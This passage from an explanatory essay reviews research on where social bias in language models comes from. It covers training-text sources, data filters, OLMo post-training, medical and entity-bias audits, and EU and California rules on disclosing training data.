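They conclude that Wikipedia has stronger gender stereotypes for certain occupations, and that this might explain the gender result. The table only weakly supports this. Male professors and female models are more typical of Wikipedia, but female nurses and female teachers are more typical of Common Crawl. Male teachers are also more typical of Wikipedia, but that is hardly a stereotype, at least in countries where most teachers are women.

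Male pronouns leaned towards Wikipedia for all ten occupations, though most of the differences weren't significant. The researchers link this to Wikipedia's biographies, the vast majority of which are about men. But the corrected pronoun score is designed to remove a general preference for "he", so a surplus of men across the encyclopedia shouldn't affect it much. It is still unclear why the gender gap rises in the Wikipedia models.

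The check on sentiment worked better. The researchers collected sentences that mentioned the identity groups and rated them with the same classifier they had used on the models. With a few exceptions, the sentences from Common Crawl were more negative than those in the other collection. The classifier might score a sentence as more negative because it contains a word like "Muslim", but it would do so in both collections, so the comparison between them is reasonably safe.

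### When the model learns a task

People mostly use BERT after training it further on a specific task, which is called fine-tuning. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned all 12 models to detect toxic comments, using 89,000 sentences built from templates and the same identity terms. They then measured each group's false positive rate, the share of harmless sentences about the group that the model classified as toxic.

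With all three training sets, larger models had lower false positive rates, and the rates varied less between groups. But some groups, such as gay and queer people, had unusually high rates regardless of the model's size or original training text. The researchers attributed this to the fine-tuning data, in which words for these groups probably appear too often in toxic sentences. An earlier study by Steed and others had also found that fine-tuning data explain most of the bias in the finished classifier.

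The test sentences came from the same templates as the fine-tuning sentences, so some of the improvement in larger models may come from learning the templates. Even so, the result suggests that a developer could replace Common Crawl with Wikipedia, get a model with less biased associations, and still end up with a classifier that flags harmless comments about gay people.

### Training on company filings

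Company filings, like Wikipedia, are an edited alternative to web text. For *BeanCounter*, Wang and Levy collected documents that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The collection has 159 billion tokens, or about 111 billion after removing duplicates, which is enough to train a model with billions of parameters. Very little of it is in the usual web collections, and less than 0.1% appears in C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl.

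Executives have to certify these filings and can get into legal trouble for false ones, so the writing is careful. Wang and Levy collected sentences that mention groups such as Asians, women or Christians and scored them with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. For the most common group words, average toxicity was at least 59% lower than in C4 sentences with the same word, and for "Asian" it was 77% lower. The text still has a gender imbalance, since filings that contain words like "he" outnumber those that contain words like "she" by about 1.6 to 1.

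To see how this text affects a model, they trained two existing models with about 1.4 billion parameters, Pythia-1.4B and Phi-1.5, each on another billion tokens from the filings. They then gave the models prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

| Model | Toxic continuations, before | After | Average toxicity, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 5.8% | 3.9% | 0.130 | 0.112 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.2% | 1.8% | 0.090 | 0.089 |

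The share of toxic continuations fell by 33% for Pythia and 18% for Phi. A continuation counts as toxic if Perspective scores it at 0.5 or more, so small changes in scores near that threshold can change the share. Phi's average toxicity hardly changed.

Wang and Levy also measured how readily the models produced toxic rather than harmless text about 13 groups. The scores improved by 6% to 21% for Pythia and 3% to 7% for Phi, except those for Jewish, Latino and Mexican people and people with physical disabilities. Even if the models became less toxic overall, the differences between groups may have grown, depending on each group's initial score.

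The experiment has no control group, so a billion more tokens of ordinary web text, with the same training settings, might also have lowered toxicity a little. Most likely, though, the filings changed how the models write, because a model that has just been trained on many annual reports tends to produce text that resembles them. Wang and Levy warn that a model trained only on filings might lack imagination and misunderstand some ordinary words. They also note that companies have reasons to be subtly misleading, so a low toxicity score doesn't make the text trustworthy.

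### Word lists and quality classifiers

Most developers filter web text rather than replace it with company filings, because they need its variety and volume. Word-list filters remove any sentence or page that contains a listed word, toxicity classifiers remove text that scores as hostile, and quality classifiers remove pages that differ too much from a reference collection such as Wikipedia.

Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven such filters to five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. They identified the people named in the text, about 128,000 mentions per sample, and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. In their paper, "post-colonial" covers both people from former colonies and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that five of the filters removed.

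| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Slur list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as the model | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, Reddit-linked pages as the model | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

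The word lists and the toxicity classifier removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, so the researchers concluded that filtering makes women less visible. The effect is real but very small, with the sexual word list lowering women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. Men already made up almost four-fifths of the mentions before filtering, which is a much larger problem.

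The quality classifiers, by contrast, removed far more text, and more of it was about men. The classifier based on a public recreation of GPT-2's WebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, raised women's share of the mentions to 24.7%.

They did little to remove harmful text, though. This classifier kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. The Wikipedia version kept 85% of all sentences and over 90% of the flagged ones. Both kept harmful sentences at a higher rate, presumably because a well-written page can still be hostile, and because the classifiers also reject harmless pages that look nothing like Wikipedia, such as those full of product codes. Developers shouldn't assume that filtering for quality also removes hostile text.

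Word lists ignore context. The five most frequent matches that Stranisci and Hardmeier report for each list include "dick", which is also a man's first name, for the sexual word list, and "married to" and "of white" for the slur list. Toxicity classifiers can use context, but they often flag different sentences. Profanity Check, one of the classifiers in the study, flagged only 36% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged.

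The content a filter removes may affect bias more than the amount it removes. Among Western women in the removed sentences, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common for Western women in the whole sample. Removing these sentences makes mentions of women slightly rarer, but it also weakens the link between women and pornography. That could easily reduce bias in a model like GPT-2, which described many women as prostitutes. The researchers acknowledge that removing such text isn't necessarily bad.

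### A figure that is easy to misread

The later audit by Stranisci and colleagues tested four filters. The sexual word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1% of the same sentences and another toxicity classifier flagged 0.4%.

The figure for Central Americans covers only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so it doesn't show that a developer who uses the word list will lose nearly everything about Central America. Suppose a crawl has 10,000 sentences about Central Americans, and the filters flag 100 of them, 99 because of the sexual word list. The rate in the audit would be 99%, although the word list would remove only about 1% of the sentences. The audit's rate is the share of a group's flagged mentions that a given filter caught. To find out how often a group's mentions are removed, we would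 have to divide by all of its mentions.

The same caution applies to the audit's figures for women and transgender people. They could reflect a higher overall rate of removal or a different mix of reasons for removal.

The audit is more useful for the reasons its two annotators gave for keeping or removing sentences. They wanted to keep 76 sentences for their practical information. One of these, which the Dolma classifier had flagged, describes how to scrape off a little rough skin to examine a wart. The annotators would have kept 22 others to keep sex workers visible, but removed 41 for treating sex workers as commodities. People disagree about such cases, and a word list cannot resolve them.

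### African American Language

Filters can affect which ways of writing remain in the training text, as well as which people it describes. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public training collections for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. For example, "He be driving" means that he drives regularly. A classifier labelled no more than 0.18% of the documents in any collection as African American Language, and only 0.007% in one.

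C4 exists in versions with and without its word-list filter. The version without the filter has 447,032 documents labelled as African American Language, and the version with it has 280,604. The filter therefore removed 37% of these documents, compared with about 8% of all documents.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automatic filters on equal numbers of documents labelled African American Language and the mainstream English of white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American Language documents. Oddly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good writing.

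These results depend on the classifier's labels, which aren't very accurate. Three native speakers of African American Language read 1,054 of the texts from C4. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts where the classifier was 50% to 60% confident, but in only 23% of those where it was more than 90% confident. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The test of the 16 filters used documents from a different collection, labeled with at least 80% confidence. If those labels were equally poor, most of the "African American" documents weren't in the dialect. Some of the filters may just have been removing spam, as intended.

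The 37% figure for the word list has the same weakness. Even so, word lists probably remove too much genuine African American Language. An earlier study by Dodge and others also found this, and removing documents from C4 made every grammatical feature of the dialect rarer. The size of the effect remains uncertain.

More text in the dialect wouldn't automatically give a model a better picture of the people who speak it. About 12% of the labelled documents that passed C4's word-list filter overlapped with hip hop lyrics. Of the texts in which annotators found features of the dialect, they judged 51% unlikely to be by a native speaker, and some came from companies trying to sound cool on social media. The annotators also rated about a quarter of the remaining texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but they agreed no better than chance on that question, so I would not put much weight on the figure.

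### From filtered text to a trained model

None of these filter studies trained a model. They show what a filter does to the text, and we can only guess whether that would reduce a model's bias or increase it. Removing insults about a group should make a model less hostile to it, but if the filter also removes most of the ordinary sentences about the group, the model has little to learn from except the insults the filter missed.

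Suppose a crawl has 1,000 sentences about some group, of which 100 are hostile. A filter that removes 80 hostile sentences and 100 ordinary ones leaves 20 hostile sentences out of 820, or 2.4%, down from 10%. A worse filter that removes 20 hostile sentences and 500 ordinary ones leaves 80 out of 480, or 17%. Both filters remove hostile text and make the group rarer, but the second increases the share of the remaining sentences about the group that are hostile.

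There is some evidence about toxicity, though not about differences between groups. Stranisci and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Longpre and others, which found that filtering out toxic text reduces how much unsafe text models produce but also lowers their performance on standard tests.

A fairly simple experiment would answer the question. A researcher could train two copies of the same model for the same number of steps, one on C4 with its word-list filter and one on C4 without it, and run a test like Huang and colleagues' on both. Repeating the training a few times with different starting values would show how much of the difference is due to chance. This would be expensive for a large model, but Ali and colleagues trained 12 small ones.

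Developers may start to filter less, for reasons unrelated to bias. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large models with enough training do best on unfiltered Common Crawl, and even benefit from text that seems poor. The experiments measured how well the models learn, not how they write about people. If developers stop filtering because of this finding, models will be trained on the hostile text that filters used to catch.

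### Regard in Common Crawl

Another way to study the cause is to measure the bias in the text and compare it with the bias in a model. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, built tools for measuring bias in text. They started with 97 words for groups, such as "Asian", "blind" and "Muslim", and sampled over 3 million English documents from Common Crawl.

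Searching for the words also finds sentences that aren't about people, because "Asian" may describe a cuisine and "blind" a date. The researchers had a large language model decide whether the word referred to a person in a set of example sentences, then trained a smaller, faster model to imitate its decisions. They did the same for regard, so that the smaller model could label each sentence as positive, neutral or negative about the person. Agreement on whether a word referred to a person was moderate, at 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but people agreed with one another about as well when the researchers checked a few of the words by hand.

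To find stereotypes, they gave every word w a score for each group a and each kind of regard r:

score = min( P(w | a) / average of P(w | a) over all groups, P(r | w, a) / average of P(r | w, a) over the three kinds of regard )

The left part is high if the word appears unusually often with the group. The right part is high if sentences with both the word and the group mostly have that kind of regard. The score is the smaller of the two, so it is high only when both parts are high.

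Suppose "terrorist" appears in 0.4% of sentences about Arabs and 0.1% of sentences about the average group, so the left part is 4. If 90% of the sentences with "terrorist" and "Arab" are negative, the right part is 0.9 divided by 1/3, or 2.7. The score is the smaller part, 2.7. The divisor is always 1/3 because it is the average of three shares that add up to 1, so no score can be higher than 3.

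Counting words alone gives much less useful results. By that measure, the words most typical of sentences about Arabs were mainly names like "Palestinian" and "Israeli". Adding regard produced a list of negative words that began with "terrorist" and a list of positive ones that included "generosity" and "hospitality". In a test against an existing list of stereotypes about 53 nationalities, the method with regard found 47% of the negative stereotypes among its 500 highest-scoring words for each nationality, compared with 25% for word counts.

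The most surprising result is that over 20% of the sentences that described someone as white had negative regard, the highest share of any racial or ethnic group in the study. Words such as "supremacist" and "racists" were typical of these sentences.

This is probably another effect of the unmarked default, since sentences that call somebody white are often about racism or from police descriptions of suspects. It fits Kohankhaki and colleagues' finding that models tend to misread sentences about white people as negative. They attributed that finding to how people write, and the pattern appears here in the text itself.

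Udagawa and colleagues also tried to fix the imbalance by discarding negative sentences until they made up at most 1% of the sentences about each group. This cut the frequency of "supremacist" in sentences about white people to 19% of its original level, and the frequency of "terrorist" in sentences about Arabs to 46%. "Generosity" and "hospitality" became slightly more common for Arabs.

They trained no model on the filtered text, so they can't say whether filtering would help. It would also remove a lot of text. If 20% of the sentences about a group are negative, reducing that share to 1% means removing 96% of the negative sentences, or 19% of all sentences about the group. One of their candidates for removal reports that three white men attacked somebody while making racist comments. Removing such reports may give a model more positive associations with the word "white", but it will also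 leave the model with less information about racist violence.

### From Dolma to OLMo

Comparing a model with its own training text requires a developer who publishes both. The Allen Institute for AI published the model OLMo and its training collection, Dolma, which is mostly web text. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared the links between gender and 220 occupations in Dolma with those in OLMo.

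They sampled up to 100,000 documents per occupation from the training text and counted words like "he" and "her" in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. To test the model, they wrote 23 prompts without gendered words, such as "On a typical day, the ___", and generated 50 texts for each combination of occupation, prompt and sampling setting. They did this with the base version of OLMo and two post-trained versions, generating over 3 million texts in total. The first post-trained version, SFT, was trained on examples of good answers. The second, Instruct, was also trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

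Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words in Dolma. Homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8%. For most occupations, women's share in the text was lower than their share of the American workforce.

The researchers' main score is the distance from an even split. With two genders, this is the absolute difference between women's share and 50%, so a 75–25 split in either direction scores 0.25.

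| Sector | Dolma | OLMo, base | OLMo SFT | OLMo Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Management | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Cleaning | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Average of all sectors | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Sectors that were lopsided in Dolma were also lopsided in the base model's output, usually slightly more so, and balanced sectors stayed balanced. Thaler and colleagues report a strong correlation between the imbalances in Dolma and those in the output for all their prompt types and sampling settings.

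Instruct has the same average score as Dolma, the training text, but leans in the opposite direction. Dolma leaned towards men, while Instruct wrote about women in most occupations. The averages can match because the score ignores direction. Women were still rarer in the occupations that people associate with men, so the pattern between jobs remained.

The researchers conclude that the base model amplifies the bias in its training text, since the average score rose from 0.25 in Dolma to 0.35 in the generated text. Some of that increase may come from how they counted. They counted gendered words in Dolma, but for the model's output they discarded any text that contained both male and female words. Suppose six of ten equally long texts about engineers have only male words, two have only female words, and two have equal numbers of both. Counting words gives a male share of 70% and a score of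 0.20. Discarding the mixed texts leaves six out of eight, which is 75% and a score of 0.25. Applying the same method to Dolma and the generated text would show how much amplification remains.

The comparison between the base model and the post-trained ones has a similar weakness, because the base model got unfinished sentences and the others got questions. The base model wouldn't have answered questions sensibly, so this was hard to avoid, but some of the difference could come from the prompts.

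### What the correlation can show

The correlation is good evidence that OLMo's base version reproduces the pattern of gender and jobs in its training text. It is weaker evidence that Dolma in particular caused it. Most nurses are women, so "nurse" appears with "she" in almost any large collection of English. A comparison of Dolma with GPT-2, which was not trained on it, would probably show a high correlation too, since GPT-2's share of women in each job was close to the real share.

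This check would take little work and make the result much easier to interpret. If OLMo matched Dolma better than it matched other collections, and better than other models matched Dolma, we could attribute the extra similarity to the training text. The most informative occupations would be those where Dolma differs from both the labour statistics and other collections.

A correlation also doesn't measure whether the model raises or lowers women's share overall. If women make up 20%, 40% and 60% of the mentions of three jobs in the text, and 10%, 30% and 50% in the model's output, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though women's share is 10 percentage points lower in the output for every job. The researchers therefore measured amplification separately.

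Counting words near an occupation is a rough measure of what a model learns from a sentence. "The plumber told her that he would be late" has one female and one male word, but only "he" refers to the plumber. Such counts can also mislead in post-training data. The examples used for the SFT version had 61% male words, yet training on them moved the model towards women. Thaler and colleagues suggest that this happened because the examples were more balanced than Dolma. That is possible, but it wouldn't explain why Instruct went past an even split when its data also leaned male. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found the same problem with OLMo 3. Female words had a surplus of only 7.7% in its fine-tuning data, too small to explain the model's shift towards women.

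To show that particular sentences cause a particular bias, researchers have to change them. With an open collection like Dolma, they could swap the gendered words in every sentence about plumbers, leave the sentences about electricians unchanged, and train the model again. If the new model wrote about female plumbers and male electricians, the text about plumbers would be the cause. If it still wrote about male plumbers, the model must have been relying on something broader, such as what the text says about manual work in general. Researchers could test tone the same way, by swapping "Syria" and "Denmark" in a share of the documents and measuring how much the sentiment scores for each country change.

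## Auditing a model whose training data are not public

Researchers can only experiment on training text they have, and few developers of commercial models publish theirs. Huang and colleagues couldn't inspect GPT-2's training text because it wasn't public. Outsiders can still send a model prompts and study its answers. Two large audits from 2026 illustrate how much this method can reveal.

### Pain ratings and opioid doses

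Doctors tend to undertreat pain in patients from racial minorities. Young and Matthews tested whether language models do the same, using the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families and several others. Each model read a short medical case, rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and made a decision about opioids. Every case came in eight versions, in which the patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. One set of prompts stated the patient's race and sex, and another gave only a name as a clue to race.

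Six of the cases were new, and the other 50 came from Q-Pain, a public collection written by a clinician. The researchers compared each answer with the answer for a White man in the same case, using the same random seed where the service allowed it. They analysed 58,080 answers, and the paid services charged them $14.68 in total.

In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. A model that copies a number can't show any bias, so the researchers replaced the rating with descriptions of behaviour such as pacing and grimacing.

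No difference between patients was significant across the study as a whole. On the Q-Pain cases, the results rule out a gap of more than about a quarter of a point in any of the 238 comparisons of pain ratings. In at least one comparison, the rate at which a model offered an opioid could still differ by up to 16 percentage points. Changing the patient's identity changed the answer about as often as asking the same question again with a new seed.

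However, six differences were significant after correction within a single model. All six favoured Black patients and came from prompts that stated the patient's race. The models rated these patients' pain up to 0.17 points higher than White men's, or offered them an opioid about 10 percentage points more often.

The audit also shows how much can depend on one name. In the name test on the six new cases, Google's Gemma 3 rated every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. The researchers had used two names per group, and nearly all of the gap came from one of them. The other groups averaged 0.133 points more than Greg Baker but only 0.010 more than Todd Walsh. With Greg Baker as the only White man, the audit might have reported a bias against White men. (The researchers didn't test the difference between the two names formally, so that could be chance too.)

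Running the same model differently could also change its answers. For White men in Q-Pain cases that stated race, Gemma 3 recommended the high dose 6% of the time when it ran as a compressed copy on the researchers' own computer. A less compressed copy on a commercial service did so 31% of the time. The two copies also ran on different software, so compression may not be the reason. A hospital relying on an audit like this should therefore check that the audit covers the exact version it plans to use.

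### Countries, companies and politicians

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, worked on a much larger scale. They had GPT-5.1 write sentences whose wording determines the right label, whatever name is inserted. In one, country X's funding claims "collapsed when partners requested verification", so the right label is "not credible" whether X is Sweden or Algeria. This avoids a problem with Huang's country templates, where a model could write gloomier text about Syria because of the war there.

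The audit used 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries and territories. Each group had four tasks with about 1,000 sentences per task. The researchers ran everything on 16 models in three languages with four styles of prompt, which produced about 1.9 billion data points. To score a name in a sentence, they gave each possible label a weight, positive for desirable labels and negative for undesirable ones:

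s = Σ over labels weight(label) × P(label | sentence, name)

They then compared the result with the scores of all the other names in the same sentence, and averaged over sentences:

bias of a name = average over sentences of (s − mean of s over all names) / (standard deviation of s over all names)

| | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Sweden 0.62, Denmark 0.60 | North Korea −1.26, Gaza Strip −1.01, Syria −0.91 |
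| Companies | Google 0.82, Microsoft 0.69 | PDVSA −0.59, Zimbabwe Defence Industries −0.54 |
| Politicians | Jacinda Ardern 0.55, Alexei Navalny 0.50 | Donald Trump −0.87, Silvio Berlusconi −0.63 |

Western countries averaged 0.277 and the Global South −0.053. Left-wing and centrist politicians scored higher than right-wing ones, and women scored higher than men. Denmark and Syria are far apart, as they were when Huang and colleagues chose their countries in 2019. But the task can reverse the result. Israel averaged 0.149 on three tasks but −0.427 when the models had to judge whether a country had broken international law.

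The researchers checked their artificial sentences against real news, tweets and fact-checked statements. For two versions of Llama-3-70B, scores from the real and artificial text correlated at 0.74 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't just a product of GPT-5.1's writing style, although GPT-5.1 had also edited some of the real sentences.

The 1.9 billion figure makes the audit sound more impressive than it is, because it comes from multiplying the numbers of names, sentences, prompts, languages and models. Any conclusion about models in general still depends on 16 models, several of which are closely related.

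Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the scores hard to interpret. Suppose one model gives three countries scores of −0.99, −0.98 and −0.97 for a sentence, and another gives them −0.9, 0 and 0.9. The country's name has almost no effect in the first model, yet both sets of scores become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The final figure therefore measures how consistently a name ranks above or below the others, not how often the name would change a decision.

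This also complicates the finding that larger models are more biased, since their preferences may simply be more consistent. Another reason the effect of post-training is uncertain is that Elbouanani and colleagues write that post-trained models are less biased than base models, but two sentences later describe the base models' biases as weaker.

Because these patterns appear in every model, the researchers suggest that training data contributed to them. That is plausible, since most developers train on overlapping web text, but the models may also have had similar post-training, which could produce the same patterns. Although the researchers had the parameters of all 16 models, they still had to infer the cause.

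### One score, several causes

The small lean towards Black patients in the pain audit is hard to explain for the same reason. Young and Matthews conjecture that post-training has taught models to be careful when a prompt states someone's race, which would explain why the lean was weaker when prompts used names instead. But medical journals have published many articles about the undertreatment of Black patients' pain, so the models could also have learned from their training text to correct for it. A filter that removed hostile text about Black people might also have contributed. The audit was not designed to distinguish between these explanations, and its results can't be used to do so.

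| Possible cause | How to test it | Can an outsider do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | Train the same model on different text | Only with a model of their own |
| Filtering | Train on the text with and without the filter | Only with a model and text of their own |
| Size | Test several sizes trained on the same text | Sometimes, if the developer says that the text was the same |
| Post-training | Give similar prompts to the base model | Only if the developer releases it |
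| Hidden instructions | Run the model with and without them | Partly, if the developer also offers the model without them |

Hidden instructions, the text a company adds before a user's message, can have a large effect, as instructions did in Chen and colleagues' trial with Llama-3-8B. Young and Matthews sent their prompts without hidden instructions, so their results may not apply to a finished chatbot.

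### Four versions of OLMo 3

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo 3 models and a copy of the model after each stage of training. Gadhia and colleagues used these releases to measure how post-training affects gender bias. They asked the 7-billion-parameter model for short stories about people in 15 occupations without stating the person's gender. For every occupation, they ran prompts with and without a university degree at four temperatures. The base model and its three post-trained versions produced 9,600 stories in total.

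A second language model then classified each story as being about a man or a woman. It was right on 90.5% of the stories for which the researchers had specified the gender.

The results are odds, the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man. The last column below shows what the change would mean for an occupation where the base model wrote about women half the time.

| Stage | What it trains on | Odds of a woman compared with the base model | 95% interval | Women, if the base model gave 50% |
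|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Examples of good answers | 2.31 times | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
| DPO | Pairs of better and worse answers | 2.77 times | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
| RLVR | Tasks that a program can mark | 3.14 times | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

Most of the change came with the first stage. The intervals overlap a lot, so the later increases could be chance. The first increase is large enough to be hard to dismiss, but part of it may come from the prompts, because the base model got the opening of a story to continue and the others got instructions.

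The differences between jobs still followed stereotypes. The odds of a woman were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist. An auditor who tested only the finished model would see both the stereotypes and the general lean towards women, but wouldn't know that they had largely separate origins.

The 7.7% surplus of female words in the first stage's examples is too small to explain the lean toward women, because a model that copied it would write about women about 52% of the time. In the text about the jobs themselves, the lean was toward men for most of the 15 occupations. Researchers therefore couldn't find the cause from word counts, even though they could count every word.

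A sentiment test could also easily have misled someone with access only to the finished model into blaming the web text for a gap that was barely there before post-training. When the prompt stated the person's gender, the base model's stories about men and women were about equally positive. After the first stage of post-training, both became less positive, but the stories about women changed less, which left them about half a standard deviation more positive than the stories about men.

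### Leaked questions and changing models

An outsider usually can't check whether a model was trained on the test questions. If a model can reproduce an unusual passage word for word, it was probably trained on that passage, but it may also have been trained on passages it can't reproduce.

Q-Pain has been public since 2021, so a model may have seen it in training. Young and Matthews point out that any such exposure would affect all eight versions of a case equally, because they inserted the patient's identity themselves. This protects the audit against finding a false gap between patients, but it could still miss a real one, because a model that had memorised the published answer might give it for every patient.

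Widespread memorisation seems unlikely, however, because the published answer is to offer the low dose in all 50 cases, and the models' agreement with it ranged from 5% to 85%. The researchers' six new cases avoid the problem of memorisation, but six are too few for any difference between groups to remain significant after correction.

The same doubt applies to tests that current models nearly always pass, such as BBQ. A model could score perfectly because it is generally cautious or because it was trained on very similar questions, and a new test written in the same style may not show which explanation is right.

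Elbouanani and colleagues' score requires the probability of each label, which many commercial services don't reveal. An auditor can estimate a label's probability by running the same prompt repeatedly and counting the answers. If the true probability is near 50%, estimating it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 9,600 answers, which is practical for one prompt but not for millions.

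A service can also change while keeping the same name, so Young and Matthews saved the time and full response of every request. They asked each provider to use the requested random seed and keep the same numerical precision, but Claude's provider didn't accept seeds, and the companies behind the closed models didn't disclose the precision. If someone repeats the audit next year and gets a different result, it may be impossible to tell whether the first result was wrong or the model has changed.

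### Replicas of the training text

Researchers can sometimes rebuild training data that were never released. GPT-2's developers described how they collected WebText, the model's training data, and Gokaslan and Cohen used the same method to create OpenWebText, released in 2019. It contains about 8 million documents and 38 GB of text, close to the size of the original.

A replica of WebText can't be exact, because some pages had changed or disappeared before the replica was made and the original cleaning program wasn't public. OpenAI published a list of WebText's largest sources, which allows a rough check. But two collections can contain the same number of BBC pages and still differ in their content about Syria.

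The replica can still answer Huang's question about web text in general. A researcher could train several copies of one model on OpenWebText and several on an equal amount of news, then run the same prompts on all of them. If the OpenWebText models consistently scored worse, and both groups stayed on the subject equally often, we could attribute the difference to the text. We could do this without knowing exactly what was in WebText, though we would need that information to explain a particular oddity in GPT-2, such as why its output favors bakers over accountants.

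This method doesn't work for most current commercial models, because their developers haven't published a recipe that anybody could follow. It would also leave out licensed books, private data and the examples used in post-training.

### Open models as stand-ins

Researchers can also study a model whose developer publishes everything and assume that closed models work in a similar way. OLMo 3 is useful for this, as was the original OLMo in Thaler and colleagues' study. With open models, researchers can find out whether a cause can produce a bias. For example, the OLMo 3 result makes it reasonable to suspect post-training when a commercial assistant writes mostly about women.

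It would be a mistake to assume that an effect is the same size in a closed model as in an open one. The models in the pain audit differed greatly on the same cases, and a commercial developer's post-training examples may be very different from OLMo 3's. Matching bias scores in an open and a closed model are weak evidence of a shared cause, since different causes can produce the same score. The case for applying a finding to a closed model would be stronger if several open models from different developers all changed in the same direction at the same stage.

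### Access for auditors

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than a model's answers. Auditors with access to the parameters can examine the model's internal calculations and train it further. The paper also recommends "outside-the-box" access to the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

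For tracing bias to text, this second kind of access matters more. Elbouanani and colleagues already had the parameters, which gave them exact probabilities but no explanation. An auditor studying a commercial model would benefit most from:

- the base model and a copy from each stage of post-training
- a tool for searching the training text for the test questions
- samples of the text before and after each filter
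- any hidden instructions in the finished product

Giving auditors more access creates more opportunities for a leak, and a stolen copy of the model's parameters would be very valuable to a competitor. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards. For bias research, the risk seems manageable because the developer could run the auditor's searches on its own computers and return only the counts.

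If only one auditor can see the training data, other researchers can't check the work, and a developer that chooses and pays its auditor may pick a lenient one. Publishing the prompts, the methods and the level of access would make the audit easier to trust, as would having a regulator choose the auditor. Even with all the data, an auditor probably couldn't afford to train a large commercial model twice, so any test that requires retraining would have to use a smaller model trained on a sample of the text.

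### Public summaries in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the format. According to Slaughter and May's *Just in time*, the template sets minimum requirements, which are less detailed for licensed data. The duty began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Developers of older models have until 2027 to comply.

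Compliance is patchy. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* is a running assessment by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which has found 80 summaries and graded 64. It lists another 46 models that appear to need a summary but don't have one, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss, which were both in the pain audit. These are some of the grades, where A+ is the best and F the worst:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
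|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

In August, when it had found only 39 summaries, the lab complained in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that most were too vague to act on. The lab's concerns include the rights of people whose work is in the data, so a summary with a good grade may not be useful for studying bias.

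Even a perfect summary of the training data wouldn't let an auditor link a bias score to the training text. The template covers the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, which would help someone build a rough replica of the data. But a list of domains doesn't show which pages survived filtering, how often the model trained on them or what they contain about nurses.

The AI Office could learn much more than the public. It can now evaluate models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is unclear whether the office will use these powers to investigate social bias.

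### California's AB 2013

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers any generative AI system available to people in the state. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that addresses twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

Popular AI (2026) explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that a summary may name a dataset's source and collection period, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works. The dates could help an auditor, because a model couldn't have trained on a test that appeared after the developer had finished collecting all its data. If collection continued after the test appeared, the model might have trained on it. As in Europe, the summary wouldn't show how the text describes any group.

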